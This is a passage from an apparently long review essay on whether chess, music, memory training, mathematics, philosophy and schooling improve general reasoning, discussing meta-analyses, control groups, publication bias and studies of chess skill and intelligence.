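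The trial had no active control group, so enthusiasm alone could have produced an apparent benefit, but this matters less because the trial found no benefit.

Two smaller experiments did include active control groups. The first, reported in Sala and Gobet's *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), involved 233 Italian children with an average age of eight and a half. One group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another had 25 hours of draughts (checkers), and a third had only ordinary school. All took a six-problem mathematics test before and after. Adjusted for age and earlier scores, the average number of correct answers was 1.64 in the chess group, 1.75 in the draughts group and 1.83 in the ordinary school group. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

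In the second experiment, 15 hours of chess or the board game Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The adjusted averages were 2.30 for chess, 1.63 for Go and 2.60 for the class that kept its normal timetable. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Neither experiment is strong by itself. In the first, Sala and Gobet assigned classes to activities by convenience, and the 53 chess pupils were too few to rule out an effect of 0.38. The second had only one class per activity, so an unusually good or bad class could have produced the whole pattern. Still, the chess pupils did no better than the draughts pupils, and neither group did better than pupils who had ordinary lessons.

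Rosholm, Mikkelsen and Gumede (2017), in *Your move*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a study of 482 children in the first three grades at five schools in Aarhus, Denmark. For 323 of them, a chess-based lesson replaced one of the four weekly mathematics lessons, about 30 lessons in all. The researchers estimated the effect in two ways and tended to find benefits to mathematics, especially among children who were unhappy or bored at school. The comparison was demanding because the other children spent the same time on normal mathematics.

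Head teachers chose which classes got chess, so the assignment wasn't random, although Rosholm and colleagues thought, based on interviews, that it was close to random. A mathematics specialist who played club chess taught the chess lessons in place of the usual teacher, and the new teacher or the change of routine might have helped bored children. The lessons were also partly mathematics. One exercise in the book, *Chess+Math*, had children count how many pieces a knight could take, and any benefit from counting would be fairly near transfer.

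Rosholm and colleagues also describe an Italian experiment by Trinchero and Sala that helps to separate the two ways chess might work. The 931 pupils came from 20 schools. Some learned chess from instructors who had guidelines for teaching problem-solving rules of thumb. Others learned chess from schoolteachers without such guidelines, and a third group learned no chess. Only the first group got better at mathematical problems. If chess strengthened a general faculty, both chess groups should have improved. The result fits better with the idea that pupils can carry over a method they are explicitly taught, although the two chess groups also had different kinds of teacher.

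### Better control groups and smaller effects

The average effect of chess lessons falls as researchers become stricter about which studies to count. For their 2019 meta-analysis, Sala and colleagues excluded 18 of the 24 chess studies, mostly for relying on questionnaires, letting pupils choose whether to take part or having no test before the lessons, and added three others. Across these nine studies, the average effect on all skills outside chess was 0.13, compared with 0.34 in the original 24. In the three that had an active control group, it was 0.05. With so few studies, the margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so these trials alone don't exclude a modest benefit.

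Researchers have run many more good trials of music and working memory training than of chess. Sala and Gobet compared results from trials that used passive control groups, which carry on as usual, with results from trials that used active ones. The children and young adolescents in these trials had no diagnosed learning difficulties.

| Training and what the tests measured | Effect size with passive control groups | Effect size with active control groups |
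|---|---|---|
| Music: skills outside music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory: skills other than memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory: other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

An active control group can hide real benefits if both activities work. If drama lessons improve the mind as much as music lessons do, a trial comparing them will find no difference. The last row of the table is partial evidence against this explanation, because memory training still beats the control activities on memory tasks, which shows that the comparison can detect an effect. Trials with three groups provide better evidence because researchers can compare both activities with no activity at all. Sala and Gobet's first chess experiment had this design, and the children who learned draughts didn't improve either.

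Researchers also dispute whether the type of control group matters. In 2020 Au and colleagues combined many earlier results and found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some trials more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. The mixing is a serious problem because the gap between active and passive groups appears in far transfer and is almost absent in near transfer.

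Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. A laboratory in Padua repeatedly reported that one memory exercise gave older adults medium to large benefits, including benefits to quite different skills. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, an activity unlikely to improve cognition. Another team compared the same exercise with a demanding visual search task and found a small benefit to similar memory tasks and none to other skills.

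### Why small trials exaggerate

Sala and colleagues found that a typical trial of cognitive training had about 20 people in each group, which is too few.

Even if training does nothing, two groups of 20 will differ a little by luck, typically by about 0.32 standard deviations (the square root of 2/20). A result has to be about twice that, or roughly 0.62, to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. But if the true effect of training were exactly 0.62, a trial would still miss that threshold half the time. Researchers generally want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the true effect to be larger by another 0.84 × 0.32, or 0.27, for a total of about 0.9. With a more lenient test for improvement only, the required effect falls to about 0.8.

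Hardly anybody believes that a few weeks of exercises could raise intelligence by that much. Sala and colleagues consider an effect of 0.30 more realistic. A trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and almost none has had that many.

Suppose that the true effect is 0.30 and that 20 laboratories each run a trial with 20 people per group. Only about three will get a significant result, and those three will report effects above 0.6, at least twice the true size. If journals publish only those three trials, readers will think that the training works very well. Even if the training does nothing, a few laboratories will get significant results by chance, and their results will look just as impressive.

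This is publication bias. It affects small trials most, and statisticians use that pattern to try to correct for it. In one method, the precision-effect test, they plot each trial's effect size against its standard error, which is larger in smaller trials, then fit a straight line and extend it to a standard error of zero. The value there estimates the effect in an infinitely large trial. A variant uses the square of the standard error. In a third method, trim and fill, they check whether the spread of results is lopsided and add estimated results for the trials that seem to be missing.

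These methods can give different results. After Sala and colleagues removed one unusual study, the average effect across all the music trials was 0.16. The straight-line correction gave −0.14 and the variant gave 0.00. Since music lessons presumably don't harm children's cognitive abilities, the researchers treated the negative figure as an overcorrection and used zero.

### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

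An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average still contains some error because the number of trials is limited. If the average effect is 0.19 for music in one meta-analysis and 0.08 for video games in another, music may be better for the mind, or the difference may be due to chance.

Sala and colleagues used a second-order meta-analysis to test whether some training programmes work better than others. They took the average effects from several meta-analyses and calculated how much these would differ by chance if every programme had the same true effect. If the averages differ by no more than that, there is no reason to think that one programme is better than another. The method requires that no trial appear in more than one of the meta-analyses. The data came from 332 samples with 21,968 participants.

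There were ten averages for far transfer. Four were for working-memory training, in ordinary children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. The other six were for music, chess, three combinations of video games and age groups, and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise. Before any correction, the averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. Their variance, a measure of their spread, was 0.0013, less than the roughly 0.0024 expected from chance alone. Chance could therefore account for the apparent advantage of music over the others.

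The four averages for near transfer, from memory training to other memory tasks, ranged from 0.20 in adults to 0.55 in children with learning disabilities. Chance could explain only a quarter of the variance. Children seem to benefit more from memory training than adults do.

| Type of transfer | All trials, uncorrected | Active control groups only, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
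|---|---|---|---|
| Memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Memory training to other skills | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All ten programmes to other skills | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The near-transfer effect remains in every test in the table, although it shrinks by about a third. The far-transfer effect is small to begin with and then disappears. Most of that drop comes from excluding trials with passive control groups.

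The correction for publication bias is the most debatable step. When the straight-line method gave no good evidence of a benefit, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero. They admit that choosing between estimates is partly arbitrary. In the final column, the ten averages for far transfer all lie between −0.03 and 0.02, much closer together than chance alone would be expected to leave them. This is probably because the rule pulled them all towards zero, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Even without the correction, however, the effect is only 0.04, or about half a point on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

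Even the near transfer may not mean that anyone's memory has improved. Gobet and Sala describe experiments in which people did better at n-back tasks after researchers told them to use a visual strategy. The strategy helped with new versions of the n-back task but not with memory tasks that had a different structure. People who practise for weeks may discover strategies like this themselves. If training had enlarged their working memory, they should also have improved at reasoning, which depends on it.

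### Is music an exception?

The case for an exception is strongest for music. In 2020 Sala and Gobet published a larger meta-analysis of music lessons for children, with 54 studies and 6,984 participants. The overall effect on other skills was 0.18, but in studies with active control groups it was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Bigand and Tillmann used the same data and reached a different conclusion in *Near and far transfer* (2021).

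Their main objection is that some control groups had an unfair advantage. In several studies, for instance, the control group practised working with the sounds of words, and then it and the music group took a test of that skill. If both groups do equally well, music lessons have helped as much as direct practice, but the meta-analysis records an effect of zero.

Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 unfair comparisons, in which the control groups had direct practice, and the overall effect rose from 0.18 to 0.21. It rose to 0.23 after they also removed studies that had no test before the lessons, and then seven unusual results. In this smaller set, the difference between active and passive control groups was no longer statistically significant. In the 21 unfair comparisons, which came from only eight studies, the music groups did about as well as the groups with direct practice.

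The objection is a good one, and those comparisons shouldn't have counted as tests of far transfer. But the figure of 0.23 combines active and passive control groups, so enthusiasm could still explain some of it. The lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of group doesn't show that they are the same, particularly when fewer studies had active groups. Bigand and Tillmann cite two other recent meta-analyses with overall effects of 0.26 and 0.28. In the second, however, the effect wasn't significant in studies done in a laboratory rather than in classrooms or community centres.

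The effect of music lessons, if real, is modest. With an effect size of 0.23, the average child who has had lessons scores higher than about 59 percent of children who haven't. Bigand and Tillmann compare this with homework, which has an effect of about 0.29, and argue that a small benefit is worth having from a cheap activity that children enjoy. They add that new trials with fairer control groups are needed to establish that music is the cause. Their view is reasonable, and it makes music the least settled of these cases.

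### One average for many programmes

Many researchers who work on cognitive training think it is a mistake to average such different programmes. In 2019, 48 of them, led by Green, argued that because the programmes differ, each will have its own pattern of effects. On this view, an average of zero could hide some programmes that work.

Gobet and Sala wrote *Cognitive Training: A Field in Search of a Phenomenon* largely as a reply. They borrow an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of whether people who like their jobs are more committed to their employers. All 30 results came from a single true correlation of 0.33, with samples of about 40 people. By chance, the observed correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of them were statistically significant. Significant results were also much more common in large organisations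 (83 percent) than in small ones (50 percent), a chance difference that a reader might mistake for an effect of company size.

Researchers studying cognitive training should check whether results vary by more than chance would predict before looking for reasons. The results vary very little beyond chance, and the main source of real variation in far transfer is the type of control group.

Training might also help some people even if it doesn't help the average person. Gobet and Sala answer that if the average is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and it is hard to see how a memory game could make anybody less intelligent. But this argument only works if the average is exactly zero. If one person in ten gained 0.3 and nobody else changed, the average would be 0.03, which is what Sala and colleagues found when they combined all the trials with active control groups, with a margin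 of error from 0.00 to 0.07. The data therefore can't exclude a small group who benefit, but they don't provide evidence for one either, and the possibility would only be useful if researchers could identify these people in advance.

The evidence that action video games are an exception has weakened. Green and Bavelier reported in 2003 that these games improved visual attention, and their studies have found much larger benefits than anyone else's. Gobet and Sala think this is probably because some results went unreported and others were wrongly presented as coming from separate groups of people. Green and Bavelier have since published corrections. In the 2019 meta-analysis, the average effect of action games on adults was 0.08 across all trials and about zero after correction for publication bias. Active control groups did not reduce the effect, which was slightly higher, at 0.10, in trials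 that used them.

Gobet and Sala conclude that researchers should stop looking for far transfer from cognitive training and that funders should spend their money elsewhere. They also think the results refute theories that predict far transfer, including Taatgen's theory of small reusable units of skill. Their advice to stop is sensible when applied to another trial of memory games with 20 people in each group. Their argument against Taatgen is less convincing. His theory predicts transfer only between tasks that share units, so if chess training doesn't improve work with fractions, the two may share very few. Gobet and Sala themselves recommend his kind of detailed computer model for deciding which programmes deserve a trial.

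Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", though they say that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the people and programmes in the trials. The narrower claim is better supported. Of the 233 samples in their analysis of far transfer, 141 were of children or older adults. The training generally lasted weeks or months, and almost all the tests came immediately afterwards. The researchers also excluded people who had chosen the activity themselves. This is the right way to remove selection, but it leaves out the people most likely to become experts. The English pupils had 30 hours of chess, about 0.3 percent of the 10,000 hours that a high level of expertise is supposed to take. No trial has followed anybody from a first lesson to a master's title.

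## What years of study do to reasoning

If hard study of one subject improves thinking in general, the effect should be easiest to find in people who have studied it for years at school or university. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of study, so the best they can usually do is test the same people before and after and compare their progress with that of people who chose something else.

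### Mathematics and "if … then"

Attridge and Inglis gave their English pupils, who had chosen either mathematics or literature, a test of reasoning with 32 items about imaginary pairs of a letter and a number. A typical item gives the rule "If the letter is D then the number is 4", adds that the number is not 4, and offers the conclusion that the letter is not D. The pupil has to decide whether the conclusion must be true. (It must, because a D would have come with a 4.)

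The table shows the four types of item, each with the same rule, and how the mathematics pupils' answers changed over the year. The effect sizes compare the same pupils at the start and end of the year.

| Added information | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Change in how often pupils accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is D | The number is 4 | Yes | Up by 0.41 |
| The letter is not D | The number is not 4 | No | Down by 0.61 |
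| The number is 4 | The letter is D | No | Down by 0.47 |
| The number is not 4 | The letter is not D | Yes | Down by 0.45 |

The two groups had reasoned about equally well at the start, and the literature pupils' answers didn't change significantly.

The two invalid conclusions are tempting because people often hear "if" as "if and only if". A parent who says "If you tidy your room, you can go out" usually also means that the child can't go out if the room stays untidy. But the rule about D doesn't cover other letters, so an F could also come with a 4. The mathematics pupils got better at resisting this mistake, but they also became less willing to accept the valid conclusion in the last row.

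Over the year, the mathematics pupils' reasoning shifted towards textbook logic, but it shifted more towards another reading of "if p then q". In textbook logic, the statement is false only when p is true and q is false. Many people instead treat it as irrelevant whenever p is false. Psychologists call this reading "defective", though they consider it fairly sophisticated, and in several studies more intelligent people accepted the last type of conclusion less often. Someone who reads the rule this way can reach that conclusion only indirectly: if the letter were D, the number would be 4, but it isn't, so the letter can't be D. The pupils' agreement with textbook logic rose by 0.49 standard deviations and their agreement with the defective reading by 0.88. The two readings disagree only about the last row, where the pupils got worse.

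Nobody had taught these pupils logic. Attridge and Inglis checked 929 questions from three years of examinations and found one explicit "if … then" sentence. They suggest that pupils acquired the habit by working forwards, since solving an equation means assuming it is true and deducing what follows. Pupils also encounter implications that hold in only one direction. For example, x = 3 implies x² = 9, but x² = 9 doesn't imply x = 3, because x could be −3.

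Attridge and Inglis also tested whether gains in some more general ability could explain the change in pupils' "if … then" reasoning. The size of that change wasn't predicted by pupils' gains on Raven's matrices or on the cognitive reflection test, three questions that each tempt people into a quick wrong answer. So studying mathematics seems to have taught pupils a particular habit of reasoning, which they applied to a test that, like mathematics, consisted of letters and numbers.

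In Cyprus, pupils must study mathematics until they are 18 but can choose how much. Attridge, Doritou and Inglis, in *The development of reasoning skills during compulsory 16 to 18 mathematics education* (2015), tested 188 pupils at one school three times over two years. Those on the intensive course had six or seven lessons a week, with a lot of Euclidean geometry and formal proof, while the others had two or three. Among the 44 intensive pupils who completed the "if … then" task every time, agreement with textbook logic rose by 0.69 standard deviations. The 63 pupils on the lighter course didn't improve. Attridge and colleagues think that geometry explains why the Cypriot pupils moved towards textbook logic and the English pupils towards the defective reading. This is plausible, but in Cyprus the trends in the scores for textbook logic and the defective reading weren't significantly different.

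The Cypriot pupils also judged arguments about familiar things, some with believable conclusions that didn't follow. An example would be "All birds have wings, and sparrows have wings, so sparrows are birds." On a scale from −4 to 4, where a positive score means believability sways a person's answers, the intensive pupils' average fell from 1.84 to 0.98. But they didn't get more answers right overall, averaging about 7 out of 12, when guessing would give 6. They must have lost about as much on other items as they gained on those with misleading conclusions, which makes the lower bias less impressive.

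Requiring everyone to take some mathematics may therefore not be enough to improve their reasoning. But the pupils on the lighter course had fewer lessons, easier material and probably less interest in the subject, and the study can't show which of these differences explains the result.

Inglis and Attridge combined this work with further studies in a 2016 book. Capaldi (2017), who reviewed it in *Does Mathematical Study Develop Logical Thinking?*, was convinced that mathematics helps students reject invalid inferences. However, the benefit was mainly on abstract tasks. Another study confirmed the trouble with the last type of conclusion. Capaldi, a mathematician, had always assumed that the benefits came from proof-based courses, but few of the participants had taken any.

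Cresswell and Speelman did test people who had spent many years on proofs. One of their tasks was the psychologist Peter Wason's card problem. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that any card with a D has a 3 on the back. People see a set of cards that includes a D, a 3 and a 7, and must choose which ones to turn over to check the rule. The answer is the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Many people choose the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing on the back of a 3 could break the rule. Typically, about 10 percent of people answer correctly.

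The share who answered correctly was 5 and 4 percent in the two less advanced first-year groups, 12 percent among strong first-year mathematics students, 39 percent among second-year students and 37 percent among academic mathematicians. The academics, whose average age was 40, did no better than students half their age. The academics and the strong students also did not differ significantly across the whole set of tasks. The small groups could have hidden a modest difference, and the tasks were short puzzles, not research problems. Still, these results give no evidence that mathematics keeps improving general reasoning throughout a career.

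Another task describes two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and participants had to say which has more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples. Only 47 percent of the academic mathematicians got this right, and the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Cresswell and Speelman point out that many mathematicians never study sampling.

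### Graduate school and practised rules

Psychologists, in contrast, think about small samples all the time. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett asked whether graduate students carry such rules over to everyday problems. They tested psychology, medical, law and chemistry students at the University of Michigan on arrival and again two years later. They also compared new students with third-year students.

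One of their questions was about baseball. After two weeks of a season, the best batter often has an average of about .450, yet nobody has ever finished a season with an average that high. The best answer is that a high average early in the season may be luck, and other possible answers include stress and better pitching. Another question was about a mayor who credits the police chief with a 12 percent fall in crime. The reply that most weakens the mayor's claim is that crime fell by 18 percent in the two most similar cities nearby. A third type of question had the same structure as the card problem. In one, a health official at an airport must decide which passengers' forms to turn over to check that everyone entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera.

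The psychology students improved most on questions about statistics and research method, and the medical students also improved substantially. The law and chemistry students made no significant progress on these questions. The psychology, medical and law students all improved on "if … then" problems, but the chemistry students didn't. Verbal reasoning, which Lehman and colleagues included as a comparison, improved slightly in every field.

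Practice at the test doesn't explain the gains. When Lehman and colleagues retested 129 other medical students after about six weeks, their scores on these kinds of reasoning hadn't risen. But only 24 psychologists and 18 chemists took the test twice, and the differences between fields in how much students improved on "if … then" problems could have been due to chance.

Lehman and colleagues then tested psychology and chemistry students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They compared different students in the first and third years, adjusting for admission test scores. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in the first year and then in the third.

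| Students | Statistics and method | "If … then" problems | Verbal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5, 64.2 | 32.7, 51.6 | 51.2, 55.6 |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4, 36.1 | 53.3, 36.1 | 42.4, 45.7 |
| Chemistry | 29.0, 33.8 | 39.3, 31.3 | 50.4, 51.1 |

The apparent success in the first row is less convincing because Lehman and colleagues separated the branches of psychology only after noticing that the overall gains were smaller than at Michigan. The natural-science branches had just eight first-year and nine third-year students. Two years of graduate school presumably didn't make these students 17 points worse at "if … then" problems, so the apparent fall probably reflects chance, which can have a large effect in groups this small.

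They attribute the pattern to the rules each field makes students practise, which are abstract enough to apply outside the field. Psychologists constantly need control groups. Medical students learn that a test can give a false positive, and that smokers are also likely to drink more coffee, which makes it hard to tell which habit causes a disease. Law students practise reasoning about permissions and obligations, such as who must do what before signing a contract. Chemists in their first two years seldom deal with uncertain events or causes that are hard to separate, so they have fewer chances to learn rules for them.

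Earlier experiments support the idea that people reason with practical rules like these rather than formal logic. Most people struggle with the card problem but can easily check that every receipt over $20 has a signature on the back. In one experiment, about 60 percent solved a problem that described a permission in general terms, compared with 20 percent for the original card problem. Students did better on problems of this kind after a brief lesson on obligations, but not after a whole course in formal logic.

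In terms of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, the practised rules are the shared elements. The rule about small samples is the same in baseball and in a psychology laboratory, though the subjects are very different. Whether this counts as far transfer depends on how much weight one gives to the subject matter and how much to the method. Some of the questions were also close to the psychologists' coursework, including one about whether learning Latin or Greek raises test scores, a standard example of selection.

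This evidence supports a limited version of formal discipline, in which studying a field improves the kinds of reasoning its students practise. Lehman and colleagues didn't study mathematicians, but if their account is right, a mathematician should be good at checking whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions and have no special advantage in judging whether those assumptions hold in a messy situation.

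### Philosophy

Philosophers practise skills that general reasoning seems to require, such as taking arguments apart and questioning assumptions. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) used surveys of 649,511 American undergraduates at 804 colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test with verbal and mathematical parts, when they arrived. Until 2004, graduating students also reported any scores they had on the GRE and the LSAT, the admission tests for graduate school and law school. From 2010, students instead rated their own habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour, and their openness to other views, at the start and end of college.

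Selection into the philosophy major was substantial. A student whose verbal SAT score was one standard deviation higher had 57 percent higher odds of majoring in philosophy. Math scores made no significant difference to those odds.

Prinzing and Vazquez estimated what the degree added by comparing philosophy students with other students who had the same starting scores. Family income, school quality and most other advantages have had much of their effect before a student starts college, so adjusting for the starting score removes much of their influence.

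| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors' adjusted lead (effect size) | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | No significant lead | 30th of 57 |
| Self-rated habits of mind | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-rated openness to other views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The lead was 33 points on the GRE verbal test (573 to 540) and 2 points on the LSAT (157 to 155). The GRE lead's effect size of 0.48 implies a standard deviation of only about 69 points. This is probably the spread among students with similar SAT scores, so the effect would be smaller if measured against the full range of GRE scores.

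The adjustment matters when comparing subjects. In the 2008–2009 figures Capaldi cites, physics and mathematics students scored highest of 29 disciplines on the LSAT, but those figures don't show how much of that lead the students had before college. In Prinzing and Vazquez's adjusted figures, which come from earlier years, philosophy students came first.

Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign that only the best philosophy students take the GRE and LSAT while more average students from other subjects do. If that were so, high SAT scores should predict taking these tests more strongly among philosophy students than among others, but there was no such difference. They also reweighted the data to make the groups more alike in background, including income, religion, politics and parents' education, and got almost the same results.

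The weakest part of the argument is that the starting and final tests differ. Most of the LSAT is logic, but the SAT has no logic section, so students who chose philosophy may have been better at logic all along without it showing in their SAT scores. Two students with equal scores may also differ in how much they enjoy reading and arguing, and the one who enjoys it more may both choose philosophy and improve faster whatever they study.

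Even if the whole gain is real, practised rules could explain it. Philosophy students spend years reading difficult prose and checking arguments, and they do better on tests of reading and argument but no better on a test of mathematics.

### Does schooling raise general ability?

Even if each subject teaches its own rules, studying many subjects for many years might build a more general ability. A 2018 meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated how much an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports that the meta-analysis covered 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, and found gains of roughly one to five IQ points per extra year, depending on the method.

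Some of this evidence is close to a random experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different areas at different times. Researchers compared the test scores of young men who had to stay at school longer with those of young men who could leave earlier. Over 100,000 of them took the tests on entering military service at 19. The researchers estimated that each extra year of school raised scores by 3.7 points.

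The gains seem to shrink as education continues. According to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, the meta-analysis found gains of 5.23 points from starting school a year earlier, 2.06 from an extra year of basic education and 1.20 from a year of higher education. The last figure is the most relevant to a mathematician's training but the most doubtful, because it depends on adjusting for an earlier test score.

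This adjustment is incomplete because test scores depend partly on luck. Suppose that future university students have an average true IQ of 110 and everyone else averages 100, and that luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores within each group. Take two people who both score 105 at school, only one of whom will go to university. The future student was probably slightly unlucky and the other slightly lucky, so the best estimates of their true IQs are 106 and 104. On a later test, the future student will score two points higher on average, even if university has taught nothing that the test measures.

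Prinzing and Vazquez's adjustment has the same weakness, but it probably matters less there. Their figures on who chooses philosophy suggest that philosophy majors started a little under half a standard deviation ahead on the verbal SAT. If a tenth of the variation in those scores is luck, the false lead would be only about 0.05 standard deviations.

A higher IQ score also doesn't necessarily mean higher general ability (*g*). An IQ score combines several tests, so vocabulary lessons alone could raise it. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), Ritchie, Bates and Deary examined whether education raises *g* or improves specific skills. If it raised *g*, scores should rise on all the tests, and most on those that depend most on *g*. If it taught specific skills, only some scores should rise, in a pattern that *g* can't explain. They found gains in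 specific skills but not in *g*.

This is compatible with the 2018 meta-analysis. School can raise IQ scores by several points without raising *g*, just as a course in sprinting could raise someone's decathlon total without making them a better thrower. The difference matters for transfer because a gain in *g* should help with almost any new problem, while a gain in vocabulary should help only with problems that involve words. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a 2020 review, describes the main purpose of schooling as training specific knowledge and skills, but allows for broader effects because school may also exercise memory and reasoning more than the usual alternatives, such as a job.

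The results for schooling are also consistent with the average far-transfer effect of about zero in trials of cognitive training. A year of school lasts far longer than a course of memory exercises, and it teaches many of the things that intelligence tests cover. We can't tell from the Norwegian reform which lessons helped, because the boys who stayed at school got more of every kind of lesson.

### Programming and reading

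Courses in a few subjects do appear to help with other subjects. Computer programming is a plausible candidate, since programmers must break a problem into steps and find exactly where a plan goes wrong. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, list a 2019 meta-analysis of programming by Scherer and colleagues among those that report positive far transfer. As with chess, it matters how much of the benefit remains against an active control group.

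For their own evidence, Gilbert and Kim analysed a randomized trial of the Model of Reading Engagement (MORE), a programme that teaches young children reading through science and social studies. Its designers wanted children to build schemas, general frameworks that make new knowledge easier to organise and use. Researchers assigned 30 schools in a large district in the south-eastern United States to MORE or to ordinary lessons, and 2,870 first-grade pupils took part. During the pandemic, both groups received MORE's third-grade lessons, so the trial compares three years of the programme with one.

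In fourth grade, 14 months after the programme ended, pupils from the MORE schools still scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the other pupils, after adjustment for earlier scores and backgrounds. That puts the average MORE pupil above about 56 percent of the others. The effect is small, but the MORE schools had started slightly behind. The trial had no active control group, so the teachers' extra training and enthusiasm could explain some of the benefit.

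Gilbert and Kim wanted to know whether better reading had caused the gain in mathematics. They estimated that MORE raised third-grade reading by 0.126 standard deviations, and that a pupil one standard deviation better at reading scored 0.56 higher in mathematics a year later, other things being equal. The product of these is 0.07, about half of the total gain. The pupils' enjoyment of reading and their social and emotional skills explained almost none of the gain.

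Random assignment supports the claim that MORE improved mathematics, but it doesn't establish how. Reading skill wasn't randomly assigned within each group, and general ability could make a child good at both subjects. Gilbert and Kim partly addressed this by adjusting for first-grade scores. They also found that MORE pupils were already ahead in mathematics by 0.12 in third grade, so the two subjects may have improved together without one causing the other.

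Reading may help with the mathematics test because children have to read its questions carefully. In one of the state's published questions, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and the child must work out how many he ordered on Thursday. A child who sees the word "more" and adds the numbers will get it wrong, however good she is at addition. The published versions of the fourth-grade state test contain no plain arithmetic. A programme that teaches children to read carefully has therefore taught them part of what the mathematics test measures, so the transfer is nearer than you would expect from the names of the two subjects.

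A trial by Fuchs and colleagues, described by Gilbert and Kim, supports this interpretation. Lessons in reading comprehension raised scores on mathematical word problems by about half a standard deviation, apparently because pupils learned how texts and word problems are organised. The MORE trial does not show whether reading lessons also help with mathematics that involves few words. Researchers could test this by scoring word problems and plain calculations separately. If MORE pupils were equally far ahead on both, the case for far transfer would be much stronger.

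## What mathematical and chess talent predicts: ability tests and career records

Selection alone could make strong chess players and mathematicians good hires for other work. How good they are depends on how closely skill in one field correlates with skill in another, and on how successful people do when they change fields. Career records show the second more directly than tests do.

### Chess skill and intelligence

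Chess players have Elo ratings, which make it unusually easy to compare their expertise with their intelligence. Psychologists have still disagreed about whether the two are related. In 2007 Anders Ericsson, known for his research on deliberate practice, wrote with two colleagues that IQ has no correlation with expert performance in fields such as chess, music and medicine. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) tested this claim for chess by pooling 19 studies with 1,779 participants.

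Chess skill correlated weakly, at 0.22 to 0.25, with four broad abilities: fluid intelligence, short-term memory, mental speed, and knowledge gained through experience, such as vocabulary. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.24, a player who is one standard deviation better at chess than another scores, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the ability test. If you pick two players at random, the better one will also have the higher test score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

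It also varies with the kind of test and the kind of player.

| Test | Players | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical ability | All | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability | All | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial ability | All | 0.13 |
| Fluid intelligence | Young | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence | Adult | 0.11 |
| Fluid intelligence | Unranked | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence | Ranked | 0.14 |

The last four rows fit a milder version of Ericsson's view, in which intelligence helps beginners but matters less as players gain knowledge of the game. However, Burgoyne and colleagues warn that they can't separate age from skill, because all the adults had a ranking and most of the young players didn't. Ranked players' skill was also measured by tournament ratings, while nearly all the unranked players took a chess test. A child who is good at taking tests might do well on both the chess test and the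 intelligence test.

For IQ itself, the average correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. But it comes from six results, one of which was −0.51 in an elite group of young players. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24.

In the five studies that measured IQ, the players averaged 120.5, against a population average of 100. People who play seriously enough to take part in such studies tend to be intelligent, but the best of them are only a little more intelligent than the rest. An employer may therefore learn more from the fact that an applicant plays tournament chess than from the applicant's rating. The rating also reflects things that may not matter for the job, such as the age at which the applicant started playing. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which players who started by the age of 12 had a 24 percent chance of reaching international level, compared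 with 2 percent for those who started later. An employer who required an international title would reject nearly everyone who started after 12, regardless of intelligence.

Intelligence tests may not measure what chess players are best at. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) used tasks that have more in common with chess. It compared 25 very strong Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of about the same average age.

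One task was the Tower of London, in which people plan how to move balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Studies have found that stronger chess players search further ahead than weaker ones, so one might expect them to be good at this puzzle. De Groot had found no such difference, but he used a different position that was probably too simple. The chess players solved 98 percent of the problems and the students 72 percent.

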